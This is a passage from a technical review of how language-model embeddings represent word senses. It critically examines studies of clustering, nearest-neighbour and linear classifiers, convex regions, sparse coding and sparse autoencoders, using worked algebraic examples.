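- Exclusive: Betsy just eats chicken nuggets (and nothing else).
- Unelaboratory: Fido is just a dog (there is no more to add).
- Unexplanatory: the lights just turn on and off (for no known reason).
- Emphatic: the soup is just delicious.

For comparison, they included "just" meaning "recently" and "just" as an adjective meaning "fair". They tested ten models by prompting them, so the results concern the models' answers rather than their vectors.

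In one task, the prompt defined all six senses with examples, and the model had to choose a label. All but the smallest model did clearly better than chance on 90 sentences that a linguist had written to be unambiguous. Accuracy was on average 24 percentage points lower on 149 film subtitles. Adding the two previous lines lowered accuracy slightly further in most models. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gained ten percentage points but still only reached 40%, the same score as always answering "exclusive".

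In the other task, the models judged whether "just" had the same use in two sentences. Llama 3.3 clearly distinguished same-use pairs from different-use pairs overall, but this was partly because of the adjective and "recently" uses. The four closely related uses were much less distinct, although several models partly separated the unelaboratory and emphatic ones. The same method clearly separated the senses of "bat" and "bank".

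The models may struggle partly because the senses of "just" are hard to tell apart. In speech, intonation often distinguishes them, but a text-only model has no access to it. When the volunteer annotators disagreed about a subtitle, Sheffield and colleagues had to consult two senior linguists. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Part of speech, inflection and spelling

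Part of speech and tense can separate a word's occurrences even when the sense stays the same, as with "walk" and the verbs that Rajaee and Pilehvar measured. A clustering algorithm splits occurrences along their largest differences, so it may group them by grammar before it separates them by sense.

BERT's clusters can reflect grammar and spelling as well as sense. *Improving Word Sense Induction through Adversarial Forgetting of Morphosyntactic Information* (Yavas, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Yavas of BERT's clusters for SemCor. Past-tense uses of a verb often ended up together, as did uses of a noun as a direct object. Punctuation marks and small words such as "not" or "then" elsewhere in the sentence also affected the clusters. The paper also cites Laicher and colleagues (2021), who found that spelling affected the clusters and that replacing each form of a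 word with its dictionary form before running BERT improved them.

### First and second sentences

In BERT, a word's vector can also depend on whether the word is in the first or second sentence of the input, which has nothing to do with its meaning. One of BERT's training tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows another in a text. The model adds one learned vector to every token in the first sentence and another to every token in the second to mark which sentence each belongs to. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so part of this marker can survive to the last layer and shift every vector in the second sentence relative to those in the first.

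Mickus and colleagues tried to measure this shift. They processed books two sentences at a time and grouped each word's occurrences by whether they came from the first or second sentence. The vectors were always closer to their own group's average than to the other group's, by about half a standard deviation.

But this result would occur without any shift. If c is the average of a group of n vectors and r is any other point, then

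(1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − r‖² = (1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − c‖² + ‖c − r‖²

The mean squared distance is therefore always smallest from the group's own average. Even if a word's occurrences were divided at random into groups of n and m, the two averages would differ by a mean squared distance of

v/n + v/m

where v is the spread of the word's vectors. With ten occurrences in each group, that is a fifth of v. Rare words should show the largest differences, and frequent words did have smaller ones in the data. Comparing the result with random divisions would show how much of it is due to the sentence markers.

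Mickus and colleagues also added up the word vectors in each sentence and compared the cosines between these sums with human ratings of sentence similarity. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.59 when BERT processed the sentences separately and 0.37 when it processed them together. The markers may contribute to this drop, but attention also mixes information between sentences in the same input. Processing one sentence at a time avoids both problems.

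### The four groups for "arms"

Yenicelik and colleagues attribute the split of "arms" into four groups partly to sentiment. They print one sentence from each group:

- a woman in handcuffs tries to move her arms from her back to her front
- a woman sweeps someone up into her arms and kisses him
- robotic arms on a spacecraft
- the arms race of the 1950s and 1960s

One interpretation is that the first three groups are about a person's arms and that their moods are scared, loving and confident. The third sentence doesn't fit this interpretation because it is about a machine, so its group may reflect a separate sense of "arm".

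The other two body-part groups could differ in topic rather than sentiment, since one sentence is about an arrest and the other about a romance. They could also differ in genre, since one of the groups for "mouth" in Tóth and Abdelzaher's study was mostly romantic fiction. To isolate sentiment, researchers would need sentences on the same topic with different moods, such as "she threw her arms up in joy" and "she threw her arms up in fear".

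### Erasing grammar from the vectors

If grammar interferes with sense clusters, removing it from the vectors should help. Yavas and colleagues tested this with BERT-base. They left the model itself unchanged and trained a small network, called a forget-gate, to transform its last-layer vectors. They trained it alongside two other networks:

1. The forget-gate turns a vector x into a new vector x′.
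2. A discriminator tries to predict a grammatical label from x′.
3. A predictor tries to identify the original token from x′.
4. The forget-gate learns to make the discriminator fail and the predictor succeed.

The forget-gate minimises the loss

L = L_predictor − L_discriminator

where each term on the right is large when that network predicts badly. Without the predictor, the gate could succeed by turning every vector into zeros.

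One gate was trained to remove syntax, such as whether a noun is a subject or an object, and another to remove morphology, such as number and tense. New classifiers trained on the transformed vectors could still recover some grammar. For morphology, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.9%, compared with 62.1% from always guessing the most common label for each part of speech. For syntax, it fell from 85.0% to 72.1%, close to the 70.2% achievable from BERT's starting vectors.

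They then clustered the SemCor occurrences of 567 nouns and verbs with k-means, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from two to six. The table gives the average adjusted Rand index (ARI).

| Vectors | All words | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.210 | 0.251 | 0.174 |
| Syntax removed | 0.221 | 0.263 | 0.185 |
| Morphology removed | 0.232 | 0.267 | 0.201 |

Removing grammar improved the clusters only slightly. Removing morphology closed less than 3% of the gap to a perfect score. The transformed vectors still contain grammatical information, so removing it more completely might help more. The differences are statistically significant, but the test compared five k-means runs on the same words with different random starting points. It shows that the choice of starting points didn't cause the improvement, but not that other words would benefit.

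The experiment also lacks a control. The gate learns to keep the token's identity, so it may discard details of the sentence unrelated to grammar. Training a gate without the discriminator would show how much of the improvement comes from discarding those details.

The averages hide large differences between words. BERT's clusters for "area" mostly separated singular from plural, although number was unrelated to the word's three senses. Removing morphology raised the ARI for "area" from 0.03 to 0.49. But removing syntax lowered the ARI for "field" from 0.62 to 0.26. One sense of "field", the place where people do practical work, occurs almost only in compounds such as "field techniques", so syntax helped to identify it.

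Words like "area" are more common than words like "field", at least for morphology. Of 540 words, 80 had clusters that followed inflection when their senses did not, and only 11 had senses that followed inflection. Syntax was a more useful guide to sense: 34 words had clusters that followed it when their senses did not, and 59 had senses that followed it. Removing morphology raised the average ARI for the 80 words only from 0.04 to 0.09, so their clusters were still nearly unrelated to their senses even with much of the grammatical interference gone.

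### When blur is a fault

The groups for "area" are a fault if the purpose is to find senses. Speakers don't think "area" changes meaning in the plural, and the senses became easier to find once morphology was removed. A shift between first and second sentences would be a fault for the same reason.

The overlap between the senses of "cover" is harder to judge. It may be accurate, because people also place related senses close together, and BERT-large reproduces the proportions of their ratings fairly well. If so, WordNet's boundaries are too sharp, and a model that put wide gaps between the senses of "cover" would represent meaning less accurately.

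The blur may also be a failure to represent distinctions that people make easily. People can tell the drink from the bottle even if they rate the two uses of "beer" as similar. Their ratings measure how related two senses are, not whether people can tell them apart, and Nair and colleagues note that relatedness and distinctness could be independent. Trott and Bergen's hybrid account allows senses to lie close together and still have a clear boundary. The F1 score of 0.752 for polysemous pairs suggests that the boundary in BERT's space is often unclear, but wrong or debatable WordNet labels would also lower that score.

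Average ratings can also hide disagreement. A mean of 0.73 could come from ten people who all rate two uses at 0.73, or from seven who rate them at 1 and three who rate them at 0.1. The first group sees a graded similarity, while the second is divided over a yes-or-no question. For the second group, vectors at an intermediate distance would match the average but nobody's judgment. Researchers could distinguish these cases by publishing individual ratings and by asking people to sort the same sentences that the model receives. The blur is a fault if people sort the sentences reliably and a classifier trained on the vectors can't, but there may be no boundary to find if people can't sort them either.

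Whether blurred sense clusters are a fault depends on the purpose, as Kilgarriff argued about word senses. To predict words, a model has to represent whether "area" is singular or plural, because the verb depends on it. In many sentences, that matters more than which of three similar senses the writer meant.

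## What nearest-neighbour success implies about clusters, regions and directions

Coenen and colleagues ran their centroid classifier to test whether BERT puts different senses of a word in different places, as the plots had suggested. Wiedemann and colleagues took their plot of "bank" as evidence that BERT encodes sense knowledge, which they think explains why k-NN works. Separate clusters would explain the classifiers' success, but so would several other arrangements, including some in which a word's vectors form one continuous cloud. The algebra behind the classifiers shows which arrangements their success rules out.

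### Three claims about a single direction

The claim that a direction represents a word's sense can mean three things.

1. One axis separates two senses of one word. For "bank", there is a vector u and a threshold t such that u · x is above t for money occurrences and below t for river occurrences. "Bat" may need a completely different u.
2. Each sense has its own direction, which is present or absent. The vector for a money occurrence contains some amount of a money direction, and the vector for a river occurrence contains some amount of a river direction instead.
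3. One axis serves all ambiguous words. The same u separates the senses of "bank", "bat" and "club".

If the second claim is true and other variation is small, so is the first, because the two senses differ along the money direction minus the river direction. But the first claim doesn't imply the second. In the earlier example, "bank" had centroids at (4.5, 1.5) for money and (1.5, 4.5) for river. These could be a shared part (1.5, 1.5) plus (3, 0) for money or (0, 3) for river. They could equally be a shared part (3, 3) plus (1.5, −1.5) for money or minus it for river, which is one axis with a sense at each end. Evidence for separate directions has to come from elsewhere, such as finding the money direction in the vectors for "loan" too. Sparse autoencoders are used to look for directions of this kind.

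The classifiers don't support the third claim, because they compute new centroids for every word. Coenen and colleagues trained a probe that applies the same projection to all words, and its results are some evidence against the claim. With 16 shared coordinates, the probe barely beat the most-frequent-sense baseline, and a single shared coordinate would probably do no better.

### From two centroids to one direction

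A vector x is nearer to centroid m_1 than to m_2 if

‖x − m_1‖² < ‖x − m_2‖²

Multiplying out both sides gives

‖x‖² − 2 m_1 · x + ‖m_1‖² < ‖x‖² − 2 m_2 · x + ‖m_2‖²

The term ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves

(m_1 − m_2) · x > (‖m_1‖² − ‖m_2‖²) / 2

The left side depends only on how far x lies along the direction m_1 − m_2, and the right side is fixed, so with two senses the nearest-centroid test is a test along one direction. If it separates a word's two senses, the first claim is true for that word.

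For "bank", the direction is (3, −3). Both centroids have a squared length of 22.5, so the threshold is 0. The new occurrence at (4, 3) gives 3 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 3. This is above the threshold, so the occurrence gets the money sense, as before.

Cosine distance also gives a flat boundary. The cosine with each centroid has ‖x‖ in its denominator, and this factor cancels too. The first sense wins if

(m_1 / ‖m_1‖ − m_2 / ‖m_2‖) · x > 0

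This boundary always passes through the origin. The two centroids for "bank" have the same length, so cosine and Euclidean distance give the same boundary.

### Three senses and their cells

Suppose "bank" also has the sense in "a bank of switches", with a centroid at (6, 6). Each pair of senses now has its own boundary. The table gives each boundary for an occurrence at (a, b).

| Pair of senses | Direction | Boundary |
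|---|---|---|
| money and river | (3, −3) | a = b |
| money and switches | (−1.5, −4.5) | a + 3b = 16.5 |
| river and switches | (−4.5, −1.5) | 3a + b = 16.5 |

The three lines meet at (4.125, 4.125). No two of the directions are parallel, so a test along one direction can't reproduce the classifier's answers. Along (1, −1), for example, the centroids lie at 3, −3 and 0. An occurrence at (3, 2) falls at 1, closest to the switches centroid at 0. In the plane, the money centroid is closer, with a squared distance of 2.5 compared with 25 for switches. Cosine similarity is higher for switches, at 0.98 compared with 0.96 for money, because (3, 2) and (6, 6) point in similar directions. Euclidean and cosine distance both give flat boundaries, but not always in the same place.

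The points nearest to one centroid form its cell, and the cells together make up a Voronoi diagram. Every cell is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in the cell stays inside it. This is because a cell consists of the points that satisfy several inequalities like the one above, and if two points satisfy such an inequality, so does every point between them. The supplement to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025) contains a proof for any number of centroids.

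WordNet lists 41 senses for the verb "run", which gives 820 pairs of senses and a direction for each pair. These directions span at most 40 dimensions, because they are differences between 41 centroids. For a word with several senses, the nearest-centroid rule describes regions whose borders depend on these directions. The evidence about BERT is the share of new occurrences that fall in the right region. The shape of the regions isn't evidence, because the rule produces convex regions for any data, even random points.

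### A band without gaps and a sense in two places

Suppose a word's occurrences are spread evenly along a narrow band from 0 to 10, with sense A below 5 and sense B above. The centroids are at 2.5 and 7.5. As with the invented grid, the classifier labels every occurrence correctly even though there are no clusters.

A large distance between centroids, even relative to the spread, doesn't prove that there is a gap between two senses. The centroids here are about 3.5 times the standard deviation within each sense apart. Two equally common, bell-shaped clusters at that distance would have a clear dip between them, but these senses have no gap.

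In the opposite case, the occurrences form clusters but nearest-centroid classification fails. Suppose sense A has two tight groups of equal size, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and sense B has one group at (0, 0). Both senses then have their centroid at (0, 0), so distance to the centroids cannot distinguish them. No straight line separates them either, because any side that contains both groups of A also contains B, which lies between them.

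One-nearest-neighbour classification handles this case easily because each occurrence's closest neighbour belongs to the same group. Each stored occurrence has its own cell, and the region for a sense is the union of the cells of its occurrences. This region can have any shape and any number of pieces.

Grammar could split a sense this way, as when BERT's clusters for "area" separated singular from plural. But a flat boundary can still separate a sense in several pieces from another sense. If B were at (0, 1) instead, the line b = 0.5 would separate the senses perfectly. In a space with 768 dimensions, one group will seldom lie exactly between two others.

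### Counting occurrences in the gap

One way to look for a gap is to measure where each occurrence lies between the two centroids:

s = (x − m_2) · (m_1 − m_2) / ‖m_1 − m_2‖²

The value is 0 at m_2, 1 at m_1 and 0.5 at the boundary. If few occurrences have values near 0.5, there is a gap between the senses. This count and the accuracy of two classifiers are enough to distinguish the three pictures in the first section from one another and from the split sense.

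| Picture | Halfway between the centroids | One nearest neighbour | Best flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated clusters | empty | 100% | 100% |
| Adjoining regions | as dense as elsewhere | errors only near the border | 100% |
| Single direction | empty | about 50% | 100% |
| One sense on both sides of the other | centroids coincide | 100% | about 67% |

The 50% figure for the single direction is based on two equally common senses and so much other variation that the nearest neighbour's sense is close to random. The invented points would score 0%, but only because they are regularly spaced.

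The count needs a precaution, because it can produce a gap from nothing. Suppose someone draws 200 vectors from a single round cloud in 768 dimensions and randomly labels half of them A and half B. Each centroid is an average that includes every vector in its own group, so each vector lies slightly towards its own centroid. In D dimensions with n vectors per group, the averages of the two groups along the line end up about

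√(2D / n)

standard deviations apart. This is 3.9 for 100 vectors per group and 12.4 for ten, enough for a clear dip even though the labels mean nothing. Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the effect smaller. Researchers can avoid it by computing the centroids from half of the occurrences and counting the other half.

No one seems to have published a count of how many vectors lie between the centroids of two word senses. The closest evidence comes from the clustering experiments of Yenicelik and colleagues, in which standard algorithms with default settings treated each word's vectors as one continuous cloud. But those algorithms had no sense labels, and they could miss a narrow gap around a rare sense that a count between two known centroids would find.

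### One nearest neighbour against a flat boundary

The second comparison does exist for word senses. Hadiwinoto, Ng and Gan (2019), in *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations*, used BERT-base's last layer in two ways. One was a one-nearest-neighbour classifier with cosine similarity. The other was linear and gave each sense k of a word the score

w_k · x + b_k

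with weights learned from the same training data, and then picked the highest score. Nearest-centroid classification is a special case of this rule, with w_k = m_k and b_k = −‖m_k‖² / 2. A linear classifier also gives every sense a convex region, but training can tilt and shift the borders.

| Test | One nearest neighbour | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| English all-words, average of four tests | 71.0 | 72.7 |
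| Senseval-2 lexical sample | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Senseval-3 lexical sample | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| Chinese OntoNotes | 87.1 | 89.5 |

(The Chinese test used the Chinese version of BERT, and its input included the neighbouring sentences.)

The linear classifier made fewer errors than the nearest-neighbour classifier in every comparison. It made about a fifth fewer on the lexical samples and the Chinese test, but only 6% fewer on the English all-words tests. Hadiwinoto and colleagues don't explicitly say whether BERT's own weights stayed fixed while the linear classifier learned. If they changed, the two classifiers used different vectors. The learning rate of 0.001 suggests that the weights were fixed, because it is much higher than people normally use to fine-tune BERT.

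If many senses were split into groups with other senses between them, the nearest-neighbour method should have performed best, so such splits are probably uncommon or small. The result also fits the idea that sense depends on particular directions, which training can identify but cosine similarity cannot.

But it isn't strong evidence against clusters, because copying a single neighbour is a noisy method. Suppose that in some part of the space, 90% of occurrences have sense A and 10% have sense B, mixed at random. The best rule always answers A and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong whenever the new occurrence and its neighbour have different senses, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Two clusters that overlap a little could therefore produce a lead like the one in the table.

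Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that learned boundaries make up for the shortage of examples that hampers k-NN. In these results, the linear classifier's lead is smallest on the English all-words tests, where labelled examples are scarcest. But those tests also include words with a single sense and words missing from the training data, for which the choice of classifier makes no difference.

### Moving from one sense to the other

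Researchers can also move a vector gradually from one sense to another and see how the model's predictions change. In *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021), Karidi, Zhou and colleagues did this with BERT-base, but moved the vectors that enter the first layer rather than the contextual ones.

1. Run BERT on a sentence such as "The event is in London" and save the last vector for "in".
2. Search for a starting vector that makes BERT reproduce the saved vector when it replaces the usual starting vector for "in". They call this new vector a pseudoword.
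3. Do the same for "The event is in August".
4. Mix the two pseudowords, z = (1 − α) z_1 + α z_2, for values of α from 0 to 1.
5. Hide the last word of the sentence and record which words BERT predicts for it.

Pseudowords carry information about word sense. In a separate test on 94 sentences, BERT's top prediction fitted the intended sense 77.6% of the time with the pseudoword, compared with 39.8% with the usual starting vector.

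The mixing experiment used 40 pairs of sentences. For "in", BERT predicted five cities at α = 0, mostly cities at 0.4 and five months at 0.8. Averaged over all pairs, the predictions moved gradually from one sense to the other. For some pairs they switched abruptly, while for others they passed through mixtures or what Karidi and colleagues call sense voids, where the predictions fit neither sense. Between "The dinner is on the plate" and "The dinner is on Wednesday", the predictions at 0.4 included "same", "usual" and "winner".

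The gradual rise in the average is only weak evidence about how single words behave, because the average would still rise steadily if ten pairs each switched abruptly at a different value of α.

An abrupt switch isn't evidence of a gap either, because the same arrangement of occurrences can produce a gradual or an abrupt switch, depending on how strongly the model's output changes along the direction. Suppose the log-odds of one sense fall evenly from 4 to −4 between the two ends. The probability of that sense is 98% at the start and 88% after a quarter of the distance. If the log-odds instead fall from 20 to −20, the probability is still above 99.99% after a quarter of the distance, and nearly all of the change happens around the middle.

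The voids are more informative, because a vector halfway between two senses should lead to sensible predictions if real occurrences fill the space between them, while a vector from an empty gap might produce unpredictable results. But BERT's first layer normally receives only about 30,000 different word vectors, so almost any vector between those is one it wasn't trained on, whether or not the contextual vectors have gaps. The experiment also covered only seven words, mainly prepositions and common verbs, and none with unrelated meanings like those of "bank".

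When Karidi and colleagues averaged the pseudowords for a sense and put the average into a new sentence, the top prediction was right 11.1% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the usual starting vector. A pseudoword trained on several sentences at once reached 57.4%. The average may have failed because the starting vectors for a sense don't form a convex region. But single pseudowords often failed in new sentences too, so each had probably adapted to its original sentence.

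A more direct test would move a contextual vector between the centroids of two senses. No study appears to have done this for word senses, but *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports a similar experiment on question answering. When a model answered wrongly, the experiment moved its internal states from the centroid of that answer towards the centroid of the right one. As a control, it also moved the states the same distance in random directions. These random moves changed the answer in 14–34% of cases but made it correct in only 2–4%. A test on "bank" would need the same control, because a large enough move in any direction can change a prediction.

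Such a test could also take two forms, which *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in its work on Gaussian mixtures. The first moves x towards a centroid, which gradually erases the details of its sentence, and the second adds a direction such as m_1 − m_2, which keeps them. If only the second changed the sense cleanly, that would be evidence that senses are better described as directions than as locations.

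### Concepts as convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed the most precise version of the region view, in which natural concepts are convex regions in a space of perceived or judged qualities. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) defines convexity to mean that anything between two instances of a concept is also an instance. If two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. Gärdenfors based the proposal on how people divide up colours and on how easy convex regions are to learn.

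His spaces have few dimensions, each with a meaning such as hue or pitch. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a property like "red" or "sweet" is one convex region in one domain, while a concept like "apple" combines regions from several domains, weighted by importance. A language model's space has hundreds of unlabelled dimensions, so the proposal doesn't automatically apply to it.

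If each word sense occupied a convex region, no sense could lie on both sides of another, but the senses could still form either isolated clusters or a continuous band. The occurrences of "bank" wouldn't all have to form a single convex region, because the union of two convex regions needn't be convex.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces two measures of convexity for neural networks. The Euclidean measure takes two inputs that the network assigns to the same class and picks ten evenly spaced points on the line between their vectors. It then passes these points through the remaining layers and counts how many the network assigns to that class. The graph measure links every vector to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path between two vectors of the same class, and counts how many vectors on that path belong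 to the class.

The split sense has one group at (−3, 0) and another at (3, 0). For a pair with one member in each group, about half of the straight line between them belongs to the other sense, so the Euclidean score would be about 0.5. The graph score depends on the vectors along the path, and it would be 0 if they all belonged to the other sense.

They applied both measures to models of images, speech, body movement, blood cells and text. Scores were well above those for random labels in all five, and generally rose when they trained a model further on the classes. But the researchers defined the classes by the model's own predictions, which come from a linear classifier on the last layer. The Euclidean score in that layer is therefore always perfect, for the same reason that Voronoi cells are convex, so only the earlier layers and the graph scores are informative.

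*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which also treats concepts in a vision model as convex regions, points out that many networks divide their input space into convex pieces. This is weak support for treating concepts as convex, because a network can assign several separate pieces to one class. As Tětková and colleagues note, the combined region may then be non-convex or even disconnected.

They also found that classes with more convex regions before further training tended to have higher recall after it, with correlations of 0.22 for the graph measure and 0.24 for the Euclidean one. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, their university's announcement of the journal version, makes the stronger claim that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn. But in the supplement, a straight-line fit between graph convexity and recall explains 27% of the variance across all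 domains together, only 12% for text and less than 1% for speech.

The text experiment used RoBERTa to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, so it didn't test word senses. Researchers could apply the graph measure to occurrences of a single word, using annotators' sense labels instead of a classifier's predictions. A low score would show that a sense is scattered among others, but a high score wouldn't show whether there is a gap around it.

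## Representing ambiguous words with sparse directions or with Gaussian regions

The idea that each sense has its own direction is older than BERT. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the static vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per sense. Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea to contextual embeddings by representing each embedding as a sum of a few directions. A newer method instead divides the space into regions, each with its own centre and directions.

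### Static vectors as weighted sums

Suppose that someone labels every "tie" in a corpus as a garment, a drawn match or the act of tying, and then trains a separate vector for each sense without changing any other word's vector. Arora and colleagues claim that the ordinary vector for "tie" satisfies

v_tie ≈ α_1 v_tie1 + α_2 v_tie2 + α_3 v_tie3

where each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If 80% of the uses of "bank" concern money and 20% concern rivers, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

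The derivation assumes a simplified mathematical model of text, in which a fixed linear map turns the average vector of the words around a given word into that word's own vector. If 80% of the uses of "bank" are about money and 20% are about rivers, the average over all uses is 0.8 times the money average plus 0.2 times the river average. A linear map preserves this sum, so the vector for "bank" is the same weighted sum of the vectors for its two senses.

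In one test, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with a single new token. They then trained a vector for each token. With ten pairs, the vectors from GloVe, a system similar to word2vec, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. The average was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. But random pairs often differ greatly in frequency. If one word is 20 times as common as the other, the predicted sum is almost the same as the common word's own vector, so a high similarity is weak evidence that the new vector captures the rarer one.

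For real words, they computed a vector for each WordNet sense from its definition and example sentences. A word's vector had an average cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors. Three random vectors in 300 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.1. This comparison favors the sense vectors, though, because the example sentences contain the word itself and the definitions of its senses may share vocabulary.

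The equation alone can't reveal the senses of "tie", because there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed the vectors of all words at once, a procedure called sparse coding:

v_w = Σ_j α_w,j A_j + η_w

Here the A_j are about 2,000 shared vectors, called atoms. Each word has nonzero weights for at most five atoms, and the procedure minimizes the errors η_w. Because words share atoms, one atom for "tie" lies close to "trousers" and "blouse". Three others lie close to words about sports leagues, drawn matches and electrical wires. A fifth lies near "soprano" and is apparently a mistake.

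They also tested the atoms on 200 ambiguous words, with eight related words to describe each sense. For each word, the program had to pick the true senses from a list of 20. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, which is about as well as graduate students who weren't native speakers of English did. Random choices would be right about 18% of the time. The program also used the word's own vector, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in WordNet.

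None of this carries over directly to contextual embeddings, because the weights reflect how often each sense occurs, while a contextual embedding belongs to a single occurrence. For "bank" in "the muddy bank", the weights should be close to 1 for river and 0 for money. The average of all the contextual embeddings of "bank" equals the frequency-weighted sum of its sense centroids, but this is true of any labelled vectors, whether or not they form clusters.

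### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions from a language model's vectors. It processes a vector x in three steps.

1. Encode: subtract a fixed vector b, then measure how far the result extends along each of many learned directions. Each measurement belongs to one "feature".
2. Keep few features active: subtract a threshold from each measurement and replace negative results with zero. The remaining values f_i are the features' activations.
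3. Rebuild: add up the features' output directions d_i, weighted by their activations.

The rebuilt vector is

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activation, so most features are zero for any given vector. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In the earlier example, "bank" had centroids at (4.5, 1.5) for money and (1.5, 4.5) for river. An autoencoder could use b = (1.5, 1.5), a money feature with direction (1, 0), a river feature with direction (0, 1) and a threshold of 1 for both. Subtracting b from the occurrence at (4, 3) gives (2.5, 1.5), and subtracting the threshold leaves activations of 1.5 for money and 0.5 for river. Adding b back gives a rebuilt vector of (3, 2), which is 1 lower than the original in each coordinate because the threshold lowers both activations.

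Real autoencoders have many more features than the vectors have coordinates, so the directions can't all be at right angles. They are designed this way because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that language models themselves store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so a great many directions can fit with little overlap between any two. A single neuron, meaning one coordinate inside a layer's small neural network, would then take part in several unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, which is different from a word being polysemous.

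### Different features for different senses

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether different senses of a word activate different autoencoder features. They took 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, using only words that GPT-2 small treats as single tokens. Half the pairs use the shared word in the same sense and half in different senses. In most experiments, they trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on vectors from the model's fourth layer.

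The test compared the feature with the highest activation at the target word in each sentence. If both sentences had the same top feature, the answer was "same sense", and otherwise "different sense". Accuracy rose with the number of features and levelled off at about 49,000. Two newer designs, JumpReLU and TopK, are meant to balance reconstruction and sparsity better, but they had lower F1 scores than the basic version. An autoencoder that reconstructs vectors more efficiently therefore doesn't necessarily separate senses better.

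The choice of score affects such comparisons. On balanced pairs, an autoencoder with the same top feature for every sentence would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and therefore an F1 of 0.67. An autoencoder with a random top feature for each sentence would almost never repeat a feature, so it would get nearly all the different-sense pairs right and nearly all the same-sense pairs wrong.

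Minegishi and colleagues recognise the problem with random features, but they still rely on specificity, the share of different-sense pairs separated, to locate where the model distinguishes senses. Specificity rose from about the sixth layer and was much higher for the attention output than for other parts of the layer. However, the attention output also had a lower F1, so its features may simply vary more from sentence to sentence. Reconstruction error rose with depth too, which could have a similar effect. These results are therefore weak evidence that senses separate in the deeper layers or in attention.

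The autoencoder's activations also differed more between senses than GPT-2's own vectors did, by cosine distance. But sparse activations are likely to be further apart for any two sentences, and subtracting b removes part of the model's anisotropy. A comparison with same-sense pairs would show whether the extra distance is related to sense.

Minegishi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the top features to see what they represent. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the most strongly promoted tokens included "shuttle" and "gravity", and for the space between someone's teeth they included "occupied" and "vacated". But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the list began with "oons", "istics" and "oon", and later included "park". These tokens complete "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "ballpark", so this feature seems to reflect the spelling of "ball" rather than dancing. The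 researchers acknowledge that the top feature doesn't always represent the word's meaning.

### Word form and superposition

Neurons can respond to word form as well. If a neuron is active for both "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside, it may combine two unrelated concepts, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, or it may just respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate these explanations. They compared the neurons' activations for four kinds of sentence pair, in which the target words had the same form or different forms, and the same sense or different senses. They then calculated

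R = (S_form − S_sense) / (S_both − S_neither)

S_form is the average similarity for the same word in different senses, and S_sense is the average for different words with the same meaning. The other two terms are for pairs that share both form and meaning, or neither. A positive R means that sharing a form makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does.

They tested nine models, from BERT-base to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, on 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor. R was positive in every layer of every model. In the largest Llama model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same form and 0.076 for the same meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so form matters less in later layers but still outweighs meaning. Form also outweighed meaning for 20 nouns from Wikipedia in the three models they checked.

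As a control, they calculated R from the starting vectors, before any layer processed them. They conclude that the models don't merely inherit the effect from these vectors, because R is higher in the first layer in all the decoders. But in GPT-2 it rises only from 0.713 to 0.735, then falls to 0.629 in the next layer. In the two encoders, BERT and ELECTRA, R is already below its starting value in the first layer. These figures fit a simpler account, in which the starting vector contains information about word form and the layers gradually dilute it.

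Sparse autoencoders don't remove the effect. In GPT-2, 18–32% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many features gave similar figures. In Pythia-410M, another decoder-only model, the range was 19–36%. The true share may be higher. The test counts a feature as distinguishing the senses if its average activations for them differ by at least half a standard deviation, and with about ten sentences per sense, roughly a quarter of the features unrelated to sense would meet this threshold by chance.

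A feature that ignores sense doesn't necessarily represent word form. Ait Hou and Hwa say that one feature, active for 232 ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs, encodes lexical form. But a feature that responds to "foot", "church" and "dance" alike can't identify any of them, so it may represent something more general, such as position or part of speech.

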